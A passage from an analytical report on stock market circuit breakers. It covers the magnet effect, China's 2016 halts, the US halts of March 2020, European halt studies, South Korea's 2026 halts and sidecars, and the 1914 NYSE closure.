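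The drawback of re-arming after a recovery is that the two lower levels would no longer be limited to two halts a day. A market that swung repeatedly between 3% and 7% down could halt each time it reached 7%, and Rule 80A shows how often that can happen if the thresholds are too close together. The 2011 proposal illustrates the once-a-day limit on each level with an example but gives no reason for choosing it over re-arming.

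## Rushing to trade before a halt: the magnet effect and China's rule of January 2016

When traders expect a halt, some may sell while they still can, and their selling can push the price down to the level that triggers it. This is called the magnet effect, and it may have hastened the second halt of October 1997. The most dramatic suspected case is China's market-wide rule of January 2016, which lasted four trading days.

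### Why a coming halt can bring selling forward

Subrahmanyam (1994), in *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility*, set out the argument in a formal model. When traders fear that a halt will lock them in, they trade earlier than they otherwise would, which can increase the price swings the rule is meant to reduce.

Suppose a fund has to sell 40,000 shares of a company by the end of the day. Normally it would sell 10,000 an hour, so that new buyers have time to arrive. At noon the S&P 500 is down 6.5% and a halt looks likely, so the fund sells all 40,000 shares at once. It sells the same number of shares as it would have, but only to the buy orders already in the book, so the price falls further. If many funds do this in many stocks, the index's fall reaches 7%, which triggers the halt.

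Traders may also become less willing to buy. A market maker that buys shares just before a halt can't sell them until trading resumes. Sifat and Mohamad (2020), in *A survey on the magnet effect of circuit breakers in financial markets*, describe how market makers in futures lower their bids near a price limit. They want to be paid for the risk of being unable to sell, and the lower bids bring prices closer to the limit.

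Each trader's decision also depends on what they expect others to do. *Circuit breakers and market runs* (Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter, 2024) compares such selling to a bank run. Someone who thinks shares are underpriced may still sell, for fear that others will sell first and the market will then close.

Subrahmanyam also considered a large market and a small one that halt together. Some traders move from the large market to the small one, so liquidity and price swings fall in the first and rise in the second. A study of only one market can therefore miss part of the effect. In a later model, which Sifat and Mohamad summarise, he suggested letting regulators add some randomness to halts so that well-informed traders could not time their withdrawal. The drawback is that traders would no longer have a rule they all know in advance, which was one of the original arguments for circuit breakers.

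A laboratory experiment supports part of this theory. Ackert, Church and Jayaraman (1999) ran nine small markets under three rules: closure, a temporary halt, and no interruption. The prospect of closure made participants trade earlier. But circuit breakers did not change how far prices strayed from the asset's true value or how much participants earned. Traders can evidently rush without distorting prices much, at least in a small market under far less pressure than in a crash.

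### Why prices fall faster near the trigger

In *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) show how a magnet effect can arise in a market that works well until it closes. The details and figures below come from an earlier draft, Chen, Petukhov and Wang (2017).

In the model, two groups of investors trade a single stock, which stands for the whole market. The stock makes one payment at the end of the day, and news during the day changes the expected size of that payment. The optimists, whose forecast is correct on average, start with 90% of the wealth. The pessimists expect the payment to grow by two percentage points less over the day than the optimists do. Because they disagree, the optimists borrow from the pessimists to buy extra stock, and the pessimists sell short, which means selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back more cheaply. If the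 price falls 5% below its opening level, the market closes for the rest of the day.

Let *S* be the price, *A* and *B* the values that the optimists and pessimists put on the stock, and *a* and *b* their shares of total wealth. Without a halt rule, the price is a weighted average of the two values:

- 1/*S* = *a*/*A* + *b*/*B*

If the optimists value the stock at $100 and the pessimists value it at $98, the price is about $99.80, close to the view of the richer group. When the market closes, the formula changes:

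- *S* = the lower of *A* and *B*

The price therefore drops to $98, even if the pessimists own only a tenth of the wealth, because nobody can adjust a position during the closure. An investor who has borrowed to buy stock could lose everything if the payment collapsed, and the investors in the model refuse to take any risk of that. So the optimists must sell stock to repay their loans before the market closes. The pessimists must end their short sales and hold some stock themselves, which they will do only at a price they consider fair.

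The optimists expect this, so they start to sell before the price reaches the trigger. Bad news then lowers the price in two ways: it reduces the expected payment, and it moves the price from the optimists' value towards the pessimists'. The effect is stronger early in the day, when investors face a longer closure and the disagreement has more time to matter.

| Part of the day gone | Largest price reduction due to the rule | Volatility at the trigger, with the rule | Volatility without the rule |
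|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 1.2% | 6% a day | About 3% a day |
| Three quarters | 0.3% | 4.5% a day | About 3% a day |

Volatility here is the typical size of price moves, scaled to a full day. When it doubles, the price is more likely to hit a nearby trigger within minutes. Chen and his co-authors define the magnet effect as this extra probability, and calculate it over 10, 30 and 90 minutes. The effect is negligible far from the trigger and grows as the price approaches. It shrinks again very close to the trigger, because the price would almost certainly reach it anyway.

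Market data from before a circuit breaker was introduced underestimate how often it will halt trading, because they leave out the selling that the rule itself causes. If the market fell 5% on one day in a hundred without the rule, a regulator who sets the trigger at 5% should expect halts more often than that. The error is largest for tight triggers.

The results depend on the measure, however. With the rule, the gap between the day's highest and lowest price is less likely to exceed 6.5%, but more likely to fall between 4.5% and 6.5%. A regulator who looked only at the largest daily ranges would think the rule had calmed the market, though minute-by-minute volatility might suggest the opposite.

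They also depend on the assumption that the stock could lose almost all its value during a closure. In a variant in the 2017 draft, the final payment can't fall below about half its starting level, so borrowers can keep some of their loans when the market closes. If the optimists own 30% or 60% of the wealth, the rule still lowers prices and raises volatility. But if they own 90%, as in the main example, they can hold all the stock themselves, and the rule raises prices and lowers volatility. The figures in the table are therefore not a reliable guide to the size of the effect in a real market.

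The published version adds that a halt rule makes investors worse off overall if they trade mainly to share risk, but can make them better off if they trade mainly on mistaken beliefs, because it stops them from losing more.

### How a halt can bring buyers back

Greenwald and Stein (1991), in *Transactional Risk, Market Crashes, and the Role of Circuit Breakers*, made the opposite case. They argued that a sudden wave of orders can keep away people who would otherwise buy at low prices, because these buyers no longer know what price they will get.

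Suppose an investor thinks a stock is worth $50, and the last reported trade was at $46. On a calm day she would buy. In a crash the report may already be out of date, and she can't tell how many other orders are ahead of hers, so she might pay $43 or $53. She could set a maximum price, but worse news might arrive while her order waited in the book, and someone who heard it first could sell to her at the old price. If she and enough other buyers stay out for these reasons, the price keeps falling even though many people think it is too low.

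A halt can solve her problem. The indicative price shows her that the stock would reopen at about $46.50, and she can change her order if that price moves. She is then less uncertain about the price and more willing to buy.

Greenwald and Stein start with a market in which buyers have already lost track of prices, while Chen and his co-authors deliberately leave out such failures to isolate the costs of closing a market that still works. Either description could fit a given crash, but a rule based only on the size of a fall can't distinguish between them. In an interview for MIT's business school (Vereckey, *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*), Chen recommended that regulators also look for direct signs of disorderly trading. He saw no obvious signs of it as the US market neared its trigger in March 2020, and thought that trading would probably have been fine without the halts.

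The length of the halt matters too. An auction can gather orders and show buyers a price within minutes, but the risk of being locked in grows the longer the market stays shut. A short halt could therefore provide most of the benefit that Greenwald and Stein describe with a fraction of the harm in the other model, where the market closes for the rest of the day.

### China's four-day rule

After large price swings in 2015, the China Securities Regulatory Commission introduced a market-wide circuit breaker in January 2016. It used the CSI 300, an index of 300 major stocks listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen. A 5% fall in the index from the previous close stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall closed the market for the day.

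On Monday 4 January, the day the rule took effect, the index fell 5% and trading stopped for 15 minutes. Seven minutes after trading resumed, the index was down 7% and the market closed for the day.

On Thursday 7 January it happened again, this time from the opening at 9:30 a.m. The session lasted 30 minutes, half of which was the first halt, so people could trade for only about 15 minutes instead of the usual four hours. The commission suspended the rule that day.

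Because the two triggers were so close together, the first halt also served as a warning of the second. An index that starts the day at 100 and reopens at 95 has to lose only another 2.1% to reach 93, which can happen on ordinary news in a turbulent market. During the 15-minute halt, everyone who wanted to sell that day had time to realize that they might have only a few minutes once trading resumed, and to prepare their orders.

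| Rule | First trigger | Second trigger | Further fall between them | Effect of the second trigger | Time from reopening to second trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, October 1997 | 4.5% | 7.1% | 2.7% | Closed for the day | 24 minutes |
| China, 4 January 2016 | 5% | 7% | 2.1% | Closed for the day | 7 minutes |
| United States since 2012 | 7% | 13% | 6.5% | 15-minute halt | Never reached |

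In the first two cases, the gap between the two triggers was narrow, and the second trigger stopped trading until the next day. The present US rule differs on both points, so we can't tell from its record which of them matters more.

Critics in China proposed other explanations soon after the suspension. Some thought the first trigger was too low, so the rule would have fired too often even with a wider gap. Others objected that closing the market kept investors from trading and prices from adjusting. Chen also blames the low first trigger. He told Vereckey that China's market is naturally more volatile than America's and needs a wider band, because a tight one keeps the market close to a halt and repeatedly causes the rush to trade.

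These explanations call for different fixes. If the main problem was that the two triggers were too close together, the commission could have kept the first at 5% and moved the second to, say, 12%, but if it was that they were too low, it should have raised both. We can't tell which explanation is right from two days of trading under one version of the rule. We also can't tell how far prices would have fallen without any rule, because it covered the whole market and left no comparable stocks outside it.

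Researchers who studied the trading records disagree. Sifat and Mohamad list one study from 2020 that found a magnet effect in the index and in single stocks, and another from 2016 that found none in the market as a whole. A third, which used order-book data, concluded that the halts did not cool the selling and that the imbalance between buy and sell orders worsened as the market neared the trigger. A fourth, on index futures, found mostly calming effects, except that the futures became more prone to a sudden drop as the CSI 300 neared a trigger.

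### The proposal to raise the US trigger to 10%

In July 2016 a subcommittee of the Equity Market Structure Advisory Committee, which advised the SEC, recommended raising the first US trigger from 7% back to about 10%. It cited evidence from China that selling had intensified as the market approached its 7% trigger.

The comparison was weaker than the matching 7% thresholds suggest, because a 7% fall closed China's market until the next trading day, while the US Level 1 halt lasts 15 minutes and investors who miss the chance to sell can try again afterward. The US trigger that closes the market for the rest of the day is Level 3, at 20%. If the fear of a long closure causes the rush, the Chinese episode is better evidence about Level 3 than about Level 1.

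The MWCB Working Group reviewed the proposal in 2021, with the four halts of March 2020 as evidence. It found no support for a magnet effect at 7% or 13% and recommended leaving the triggers unchanged. It drew no conclusion about Level 3 because it had no data on it.

The group based its argument on where the index stopped falling. On 11 March the S&P 500 fell as much as 6.07%, short of the 7% trigger, before rising again. On the four halt days it fell past 7% and reached a different low each time, always short of the next trigger at 13%. The group inferred that prices had settled where buyers and sellers agreed, and that these levels had no particular tie to the triggers.

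This is reasonable evidence against a pull so strong that any market near a trigger must hit it. It is much weaker evidence against the effect in the theories, which is that a nearby trigger makes the market fall faster and makes a halt more likely. Rushed selling could bring the index to a 7% fall sooner than the news alone would have, and the index could still go on to fall by 8% or 10%. Detecting this effect requires looking at trading in the minutes before the halt.

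On three of the four days there was little trading before the halt to examine, because the halt came within six minutes of the opening, and on 16 March it came after one second. On 18 March, the index slid for about two hours before the halt. The Working Group's report gives useful figures for that day, although it did not use them in its argument about the magnet effect. Between 12:50 and 12:55 p.m., just before the halt at 12:56, the number of shares offered or sought at the best prices was similar to January's in most groups of stocks, so market makers had apparently not pulled back. This is better evidence against a magnet effect than the turning points are, but it covers only five minutes on one day.

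The group was also judging a rule that its own members operate, and it included no outsiders. It consisted of representatives of the exchanges and of FINRA, which oversees brokers, with six advisers from BlackRock, Citadel Securities, Hudson River Trading, Jane Street, Morgan Stanley and Virtu Financial. They knew the market well, and one member who had served on the 2016 subcommittee changed their mind after seeing the new data.

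The Working Group wrote that the evidence did not support the conclusion that the triggers create a magnet effect. In its order of March 2022, the SEC put this more strongly, describing the group as concluding that the evidence supports the absence of a magnet effect. Four halts are too few to support that stronger claim.

### Did traders hold back in March 2020?

The World Federation of Exchanges, the exchanges' international industry group, also studied the same four halts, using detailed records of trades and quotes. It found that traders tended to avoid aggressive trading just before the halts. Aggressive trading means accepting whatever price is available in order to trade at once, so a rush to sell should produce more of it.

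The federation compared the smallest companies in the S&P 500 with similar ones just outside it and found no significant difference. This shows that belonging to the index, or being held by index funds, had little effect, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the halt rule, because a market-wide halt stops trading in both groups. Like the Working Group, the federation had little trading to study before the three early halts. Its members run circuit breakers, and its chief executive presented the results as evidence that the US rules are well designed.

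The published paper by Chen and his co-authors supports the opposite conclusion. It uses trades in E-mini S&P 500 futures from 2013 to 2020 and measures how far the market was from the nearest trigger at each moment. Vereckey reports that volatility, trading volume and the likelihood of sharp falls all rose as that distance shrank, and that volatility rose faster and faster close to the trigger, all of which fits the model.

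It would also fit a market that simply becomes more volatile when it crashes. The market nears a trigger only after a large fall, and large falls bring heavy trading with or without a halt rule. The eight years of data also include few such falls. Between April 2013, when the present rule began, and the end of 2020, the S&P 500 fell by 6% or more on only five days, all in March 2020.

The two studies may not contradict each other. Someone who wants to reduce exposure to the whole market quickly can sell futures in one order instead of selling hundreds of stocks. So traders could have rushed in the futures market while holding back in single stocks, much as in Subrahmanyam's two-market model. Testing this would require records from both markets for the same minutes.

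### Evidence from other markets

Market-wide halts are so rare that the British government review *Stock market circuit breakers* considered them hard to test reliably. Most studies of the magnet effect therefore look at limits and pauses in single stocks or futures. Of the 33 studies listed in Sifat and Mohamad's survey, 21 found the effect.

| Data used | Found a magnet effect | Did not |
|---|---|---|
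| Prices during the day | 14 | 7 |
| End-of-day prices only | 7 | 5 |

Counting studies is a poor way to settle whether the magnet effect exists, because many of them share the same weaknesses. End-of-day prices can't show what traders did as the price neared a limit. Even with better data, researchers rarely know what the price would have done without the limit. They often compare stocks that hit a limit with stocks that moved almost as far, but the second group may have had less serious news. A stock that has just fallen 8% on bad results may well fall to 10% for the same reason, and this would look like a magnet effect. Only a few studies try to separate the effect from ordinary momentum. Sifat and Mohamad think these problems help explain why regulators have paid so little attention to the research.

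A stronger design compares stocks that have a limit with stocks that do not. Sifat and Mohamad describe a 2016 study by Brogaard and Roshak that did this for the 2,000 largest US stocks. It tracked extreme price moves before and after the exchanges introduced single-stock circuit breakers in 2010, using stocks that the rule did not yet cover as the comparison. The results suggested that well-informed traders held back near the limit to avoid triggering it, the reverse of a magnet effect.

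*Is There a Magnet Effect of Rule-Based Circuit Breakers in Times of High-Frequency Trading?* examines a larger sample of short halts, 3,271 interruptions on two major European trading venues. As prices neared the trigger, trading slowed, volatility eased, and falling prices began to recover. The result was the same whether or not the venue disclosed its price limits. Hiding the trigger should have made a difference if traders had been racing to beat it, so the result counts against both such a race and Subrahmanyam's suggestion that uncertainty about the halt would help.

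These results fit the idea that people rush mainly to escape a long closure. In the laboratory, closure made traders hurry, and in China and in the United States in 1997, the second trigger ended trading for the day. But Hautsch and Horvath (2019) found a magnet effect in Nasdaq stocks between 2010 and 2014, when a pause in a single stock normally lasted only about five minutes.

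## What happened after trading resumed: the United States in 2020 and South Korea in 2026

Most of a circuit breaker's promised benefit comes after the halt. US exchanges have published detailed records of what followed the four market-wide halts of March 2020. South Korea had ten or eleven such halts between January and early November 2026.

### The four US halts of March 2020

The MWCB Working Group reconstructed each halt day. The percentages are changes in the S&P 500 from the previous day's close.

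| Date | Trigger reached | First reopening auctions | Lowest point after the halt | Close |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | 9:49:13 a.m. | −8.01% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | 9:50:44 a.m. | −9.58% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | 9:45:01 a.m. | −12.18% | −12% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | 1:11:17 p.m. | −9.83% | −5.2% |

After each halt, the index fell further at some point that day. It closed above the level at which trading had stopped only on 18 March. The rule is meant to make a fall orderly, not to prevent it, so the closes on the other three days don't show that those halts failed. Closing prices also reflect hours of later news. On 16 March, for example, the market recovered during the day, then fell in the last 35 minutes after President Trump said that the virus might not be under control until July or August.

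The market remained volatile on the days after the halts. The index rose 9.3% on 13 March and 6% on 17 March, after the Federal Reserve announced a new lending facility and the government signalled support for payments to individuals. Nobody can say how much of either rise came from relief after the previous day's halt and how much came from the news.

### What the exchanges measured

The group therefore looked at how well the market worked after it reopened. It compared the four halt days with January 2020, a calm month, and with the other trading days between 24 February and 1 May, when prices moved sharply.

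The first measure was the size of the auctions, because few shares would have changed hands when trading restarted if a halt had scared buyers and sellers away. The reopening auctions were smaller than normal opening auctions, but many stocks had already held an opening auction a few minutes earlier. On the three days with morning halts, the two auctions together were about as large as a normal opening auction in January. On 16 March, when most S&P 500 stocks had not opened on their main exchange before the halt, the reopening auctions alone were about that size.

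Stocks also reopened quickly, with every S&P 500 stock trading again within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. The fastest restart was on 18 March. All the stocks had been trading for hours before the halt that day, so their prices were easier to judge, and firms had already been through the procedure three times in just over a week.

The group measured volatility as the size of the change, from one second to the next, in the midpoint between each stock's best buy and sell prices. A midpoint that goes from $50.00 to $50.01 has moved two basis points, or 0.02 percent. These changes were larger on the halt days than in either comparison period, but they shrank soon after trading resumed.

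The group gave two accounts of where volatility then settled. In its detailed analysis, it wrote that company shares settled near the level of the other turbulent days that spring, and that only exchange-traded funds came close to January's level. In its conclusions, it wrote that volatility in general had settled near January's level. Only the second account would mean that the market had become calm, rather than just stopped getting worse.

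The group also counted single-stock pauses after each restart, since a large number could mean that stocks had reopened too early or at bad prices. Most of these pauses came at the upper price band, as prices rebounded from the morning's lows, though on 18 March pauses at the upper and lower bands were about equally common. The most pauses followed the 16 March halt, which came after only one second of trading.

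When trading resumed after the market-wide halts of 2020, NYSE Arca and Cboe's BZX exchange used auction collars that widened in steps, but Nasdaq did not yet have them for such restarts. Funds without these collars were more likely to pause again, both within five minutes of reopening and within 30. All the funds went through the same halts on the same days, which makes this comparison more useful than most in the review. But the exchanges list different funds, so the collars may not explain the whole gap.

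The group concluded that the halts appeared to have had "the intended effect of calming volatility in the market, without causing harm".

### Why the SEC did not accept that the halts calmed the market

The SEC agreed with half of that conclusion when it made the rule permanent in 2022. It found that the exchanges had stopped and restarted trading as designed and that the halts did not appear to have harmed the market, but it considered the evidence that they calmed the market inconclusive.

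Its main reason was the time of day. US stocks are normally most volatile just after the opening, calm down during the day and become more volatile again near the close. Suppose a stock's midpoint normally moves by two basis points a second at 9:35 and by one at 9:50. If a halt fills the time between, volatility will be half as high after the halt as before it, even if the halt had no effect. Three of the four halts came during this early period.

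Those three also left almost no earlier trading to compare with, and many stocks had not yet opened on their main exchange.

The midday halt of 18 March is a better test, but its results are mixed. The SEC noted that volatility seemed to rise in some securities after that halt. In smaller stocks and funds, the number of shares offered or sought at the best prices fell around 1:30 p.m. but was back to normal by 2:00. The SEC also found that smaller stocks were more volatile after the three morning halts than in the first five minutes of trading. It did not attribute these increases to the halts, because the data could not show whether the halts raised volatility or reduced it.

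The finding of no apparent harm has a similar weakness. Auction sizes and price changes show whether the market was working again after the restart, but not how much someone lost if they needed to sell at 9:40, had to wait until 9:50 and then got a lower price. The safest reading of the SEC's judgement is that a 15-minute halt did not break the opening process, even when it began one second after the opening bell.

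### Thousands of halts in Europe

Four halts are too few to separate the effect of a halt from everything else that happens on a bad trading day. There are many more halts to study in the European Union, where exchanges halt single stocks and not the whole market. *Market impacts of circuit breakers* (Guillaumie, Loiacono and colleagues, 2020), a working paper from the EU's securities regulator, covers 10,000 financial instruments from April to December 2016 and records 8,896 halts on 20 trading venues.

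A typical European halt begins when an order would trade at a price too far from that of the last trade or auction. The exchange switches the stock to an auction, collects orders for a few minutes and then resumes continuous trading. Halts lasted about four minutes on average on most venues, but ten minutes in Milan and twelve in Brussels.

Guillaumie and colleagues compared volatility and the spread in the minutes just before and just after each halt. The spread is the gap between the best buy and sell prices, and a wider spread makes trading more expensive. The table gives the average change in basis points for halted stocks.

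| Time compared on each side of the halt | Change in volatility | Change in spread |
|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | +0.39 (not statistically significant) | +3.44 |
| 5 minutes | −0.36 | +1.84 |
| 10 minutes | −1.70 | +0.79 |

In the first two minutes after a restart, prices were no less volatile than before and trading cost more, with the spread about 1.7 cents wider on a €50 share. Over ten minutes, volatility was lower and the spread was less than half a cent wider. The five-minute result is weak, because the average fell while the median rose slightly.

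The researchers excluded more than half of the halts because there was no undisturbed trading around them to measure. These halts fell in the first or last 15 minutes of the day, or within ten minutes of another halt in the same stock. The main results therefore describe isolated halts on fairly ordinary days, whereas the US halts of 2020 came during a crash and mostly at the open.

To see what happens under stress, they separately examined 24 June 2016, the day after Britain voted to leave the European Union. They counted 1,250 halts that day, 658 of them within ten minutes of another halt in the same stock. After the last halt in such a series, volatility over ten minutes was 24 basis points lower than before the first one, and the spread was 60 basis points narrower. The fall in volatility was many times larger than on ordinary days, when the spread widened after halts. But these improvements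 are harder to attribute to the halts, because the before and after periods can be far apart when a stock halts several times, which gives the market more time to settle by itself.

The study also tested whether the auction during a halt finds a better price. Let *P*₀ be the average price in the ten minutes before the halt, *P*₁ the last price before it, *P*₂ the auction price and *P*₃ the average price in the ten minutes after it. The first step estimates how much of the move before the halt lasted:

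- ln(*P*₃/*P*₀) = *α* + *β* ln(*P*₁/*P*₀) + *ε*

A *β* of 1 means the earlier move held on average, while a lower value means the price had overshot and partly came back. For all stocks, *β* was 1.02, which is statistically indistinguishable from 1. For large companies it was 0.80, so on average only 0.8 of each additional percentage point of movement before the halt remained afterwards.

The remainder, *ε*, is the part of the later price that the earlier move did not predict. The second step asks how much of it the auction price already contained:

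- ln(*P*₂/*P*₁) = *α*′ + *β*′*ε* + *γ*

For large companies *β*′ was 0.30, which means that the auction accounted for about 30% of the surprise and later trading for the rest. In the routine midday auctions that some exchanges hold, it was 0.12. Auctions during a halt therefore seem to help find a price. The comparison overstates their advantage a little, because halts often follow news, so there is more to find out than at an ordinary midday.

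Many of the halted stocks also traded on other exchanges that stayed open, but trading there mostly stopped because investors waited for the stock's main exchange to set a price. Guillaumie and colleagues call this a "hidden" circuit breaker. The drop in trading suggests that US exchanges lose little by making a stock's other venues wait for its main exchange to reopen.

Earlier research is less favourable to long closures. Goldstein and Kavajecz studied the New York Stock Exchange after the halts of 27 October 1997, the second of which closed the market overnight. Many orders expired, and traders were reluctant to re-enter them the next morning, so the order books were thin.

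### South Korea's circuit breakers in 2026

The Korea Exchange runs a main stock market, tracked by the KOSPI index, and a smaller one with many technology companies, tracked by the KOSDAQ. When the KOSPI falls 8% from the previous close, the exchange stops trading on the main market for 20 minutes and then reopens it with an auction. Larger falls trigger higher levels of the circuit breaker.

On Friday 6 November 2026 the KOSPI opened about 2% lower and reached the 8% trigger three minutes later, according to The Korea Herald's *Trading of KOSPI stocks suspended amid tech sell-off* (2026). US technology shares had dropped overnight because investors feared that the midterm election results would slow the construction of AI data centres. The S&P 500 had lost 4.4%, well short of the fall needed to halt US trading.

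The 20 minutes ended at 9:23 a.m. At 9:34, shortly after trading had resumed, the exchange suspended computerised selling for another five minutes under a separate rule, according to Xinhua's *S. Korean stocks plunge over 8 pct amid tech sell-offs* (2026). *코스피, 서킷브레이커 발동 후 5100선 회복…코스닥도 낙폭 축소* (이, 2026) reported that the index was back above 5,100 by early afternoon. It was then down about 5%.

The afternoon recovery followed both the halt and a government intervention, so the halt may not have caused it alone. 송 (2026), in *증시 급락에 과도한 반대매매 막는다…“신용융자 담보비율 의무 3개월 면제”*, described an emergency measure that ministers discussed at 10:30 that morning. Investors who borrow from a broker to buy shares must keep enough collateral in their account. When prices fall and the collateral runs short, the broker sells their shares, which pushes prices down further. The government waived brokers' duty to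 enforce the required collateral ratios for three months.

Reporters disagreed about how many halts there had been that year. A Yonhap report in The Korea Herald called this the tenth time in 2026 that the exchange had used a circuit breaker, without specifying whether that included the KOSDAQ. 윤 (2026), in *미국발 'AI 쇼크' 韓 증시 초토화⋯'검은 금요일' 코스피 5000선 붕괴*, counted it as the eleventh on the KOSPI alone. They can't both be right, because even a total for both markets couldn't be smaller than the KOSPI's own count. By either count, halts had become more frequent, since the one on 26 June was only the fifth of the year, according to The Korea Times' *Bourse operator issues circuit breaker for KOSPI on sharp fall* (2026).

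The United States has had only four market-wide halts since 2012, even though its first trigger is lower than South Korea's. Part of the reason is the make-up of South Korea's index, the KOSPI. Two memory-chip makers, Samsung Electronics and SK hynix, accounted for about 46% of its value on 6 November, according to 파이낸셜뉴스's *66개종목 연중 최저가·코스피 이틀간 11% 폭락…숫자로 본 증시급락(종합)* (2026). Right after the halt began, they were down 10% and 12%. On those figures, the two companies alone took about five percentage points off the index. In such a market, an index trigger works almost like a single-stock trigger, except that it also halts trading in every other stock.

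### A record year for the sidecar

The rule that suspended computerised selling at 9:34 is called the sidecar. As Lee (2026) explains in *Korea's sidecar system faces test as triggers hit record high*, it dates from 1996 and covers program trading, in which computers buy or sell many stocks at once. Program traders often react to the price of stock index futures, so a sudden move in futures can spread to the stocks themselves. The sidecar is meant to interrupt that spread.

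On the KOSPI, a sidecar starts when futures on the KOSPI 200, an index of 200 large companies, have been up or down at least 5% for one minute. On the KOSDAQ, futures must move at least 6% and the stock index at least 3% in the same direction. The exchange then suspends program selling after a fall (a sell-side sidecar) or program buying after a rise (a buy-side sidecar) for five minutes. Ordinary orders and futures trading continue.

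By 23 September 2026, the KOSPI had had 49 sidecars that year and the KOSDAQ 32 (Im, 2026, *Do South Korea's sidecars still serve purpose?*), compared with 26 and 19 in all of 2008, the year of the global financial crisis. The combined total for 2026 reached 101 on 24 November (홍, 2026, *벌써 101번째 사이드카 …‘미장’ 외국인 피리 소리에 ‘춤바람’ 난 ‘국장’*).

Of the 49 KOSPI sidecars, 24 followed rises and 25 followed falls, according to 이데일리's *사이드카가 일상이 된 증시* (2026). Prices often reversed from one day to the next. On 15 October the KOSDAQ went through a sell-side sidecar and then a full halt, and fell more than 7%. The next day it rose fast enough to trigger a buy-side sidecar at 12:55 p.m., according to The Korea Times' *KRX issues buy-side sidecar amid KOSDAQ's sharp increase* (2026). The index was then up 5.3% for the day but at least 2% below its level before the fall.

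The same thing happened on the KOSPI in November. The Korea Times' *Bourse operator activates sell-side sidecar for KOSPI on sharp fall* (2026) reported a sell-side sidecar on the 23rd, the second trading day in a row with one. A buy-side sidecar followed at 9:06 the next morning.

Prices whipsawed, but the rule itself did not, since every sidecar ended after five minutes as planned. But the rule measures each move from the last close and takes no account of the previous day's move, so a 5% fall and the rebound from it can each trigger a sidecar. A trigger that suited the market of 2008 will fire frequently in a market that often moves 5% in a day, much as New York's old Rule 80A did by 1998.

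### Critics and defenders of the sidecar

Lee reports two main criticisms of the sidecar. The first is that orders pile up during the five-minute suspension and flood in when it ends, so the sidecar delays a burst of selling without reducing it. The second is that five minutes is too short to change what investors think or where the market is heading. Critics also suspect a magnet effect.

As evidence, they point to 28 and 29 July. On both days a sell-side sidecar began in early trading, prices kept falling, and a full market halt followed. These two days are weak evidence about the rule, because a market on its way to an 8% fall will usually pass 5% first, so a sidecar will come before most halts whether or not it works. By 윤's count, the KOSPI had at most nine halts before late August, against 25 sell-side sidecars, so at least 16 sidecars were not followed by a halt. This doesn't prove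 that the rule works either, because many 5% falls would have stopped short of 8% anyway.

Another complaint is that the sidecar is triggered too often. 서 (2026), in *잦아진 사이드카, '비상벨'의 신뢰를 되살릴 때다*, compares it to an emergency bell that rings every other day, which investors will learn to ignore. This is a serious problem if the rule works mainly as a warning, but if it works by holding back program orders, it should work equally well however often it is triggered, whether or not anyone pays attention.

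Shin Se-don, an emeritus professor of economics whom Lee interviewed, replied that the market had been badly overheated and some correction was inevitable. He said nobody had complained while prices were rising abnormally. His reply answers the criticism that the sidecar failed because prices kept falling. It doesn't answer the critics' other point, because even if the sidecar can't be expected to stop a justified fall, it might still be useless for everything else.

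The Korea Exchange gives a narrower defence. It says the sidecar keeps shocks from passing between the futures and stock markets, and it has ruled out abolishing the rule for now, according to 박 (2026), *"올해만 68번 울렸다"···30년 된 '사이드카' 무용론 확산*. Experts in the same article want the rule completely overhauled or abolished, arguing that it predates algorithmic trading. The exchange's claim can at least be tested. If the sidecar works, stock prices should follow futures less closely during the five-minute suspension of program orders, and should not simply catch up in the minute after it ends.

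The United States introduced its own sidecar in 1988, when many people blamed program trading for the previous year's crash. Lee writes that it ended in 1999, after the SEC found that such halts could make it harder for the market to find the right price. South Korea still had its KOSPI sidecar in late November 2026, with the same 5% trigger and one-minute condition.

### The day without a halt

Every result so far compares trading after a halt with trading before it or on other days. A regulator wants to know how the same day would have gone if trading had continued, but nobody can observe that.

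Guillaumie and colleagues explain why they could not rely on several substitutes. One is to compare halts with near misses, as Brugler and Linton did in London using price moves that stopped within one percentage point of the trigger. This method requires knowing the exact trigger, which only about half of the European venues publish. Another is to compare a halted stock with similar stocks that kept trading. But a halt in one stock can change trading in the others, so they no longer show what an undisturbed market looks like.

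South Korea's record may allow a better comparison than any of these, because its sidecar has a public trigger, a one-minute condition and a hundred cases in a single year. Researchers could compare days when the futures stayed 5% down for just over a minute with days when they recovered after 50 seconds. The two groups should be similar in most ways, except that only the first had a sidecar. They would still differ in one other way, since buyers may already have returned when a market recovers within the minute.

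Even a good study of this kind would provide only an estimate of the average effect of suspending program orders for five minutes when price moves are close to the trigger. That estimate would be of little use for judging a 20-minute halt of the whole market after an 8% fall, and it could not be used to determine where the KOSPI would have closed on 6 November if the exchange had let trading continue.

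## Closures with no end date, and how those markets reopened

Every halt described so far ended under a rule the exchange had written before the crisis. In a discretionary halt, people decide at the time to close a market and decide later when to reopen it. New York's stock exchange closed this way in 1914, and so did London's nickel market and Moscow's stock market in 2022. Hong Kong's stock exchange did announce an end date when it closed in October 1987, but it chose the date that morning, with no assurance that the market would be ready by then.

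### New York, 1914

On Thursday 30 July 1914, as war spread in Europe, prices on the New York Stock Exchange fell sharply. The exchanges in Berlin, Vienna and Paris had already stopped trading, and London closed the next morning. If New York had opened that Friday, it would have been the only large market where the world's investors could still sell.

The exchange's president, Noble (1915), writes in *The New York Stock Exchange in the Crisis of 1914* that 36 of the 42 members of its Governing Committee met shortly before the opening. A large majority voted to close "until further notice", and the meeting ended four minutes before trading was due to start. The committee also suspended the delivery of shares already sold, so the buyers of about $100 million of stock did not have to pay at once.

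Noble insists that the exchange acted on its own. The city's bankers had not agreed on a view, and one leading bank president opposed the closure. Advisor Perspectives' *The Great War, the NYSE and a Legacy of Strength* (2014) sides with economist William Silber, who gives Treasury Secretary William McAdoo a large role. According to NYU Stern's summary of Silber's account, the delay gave the United States time to export grain and bring in gold.

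Both accounts could be right, because the committee could have voted freely that morning and still kept the exchange closed for reasons that suited the Treasury. Noble himself gives a reason close to Silber's, that Europeans owned many American securities and would have sold them to pay for the war, draining money from New York. He compares the exchange to a cashier's window that a bank shuts during a run to gain time.

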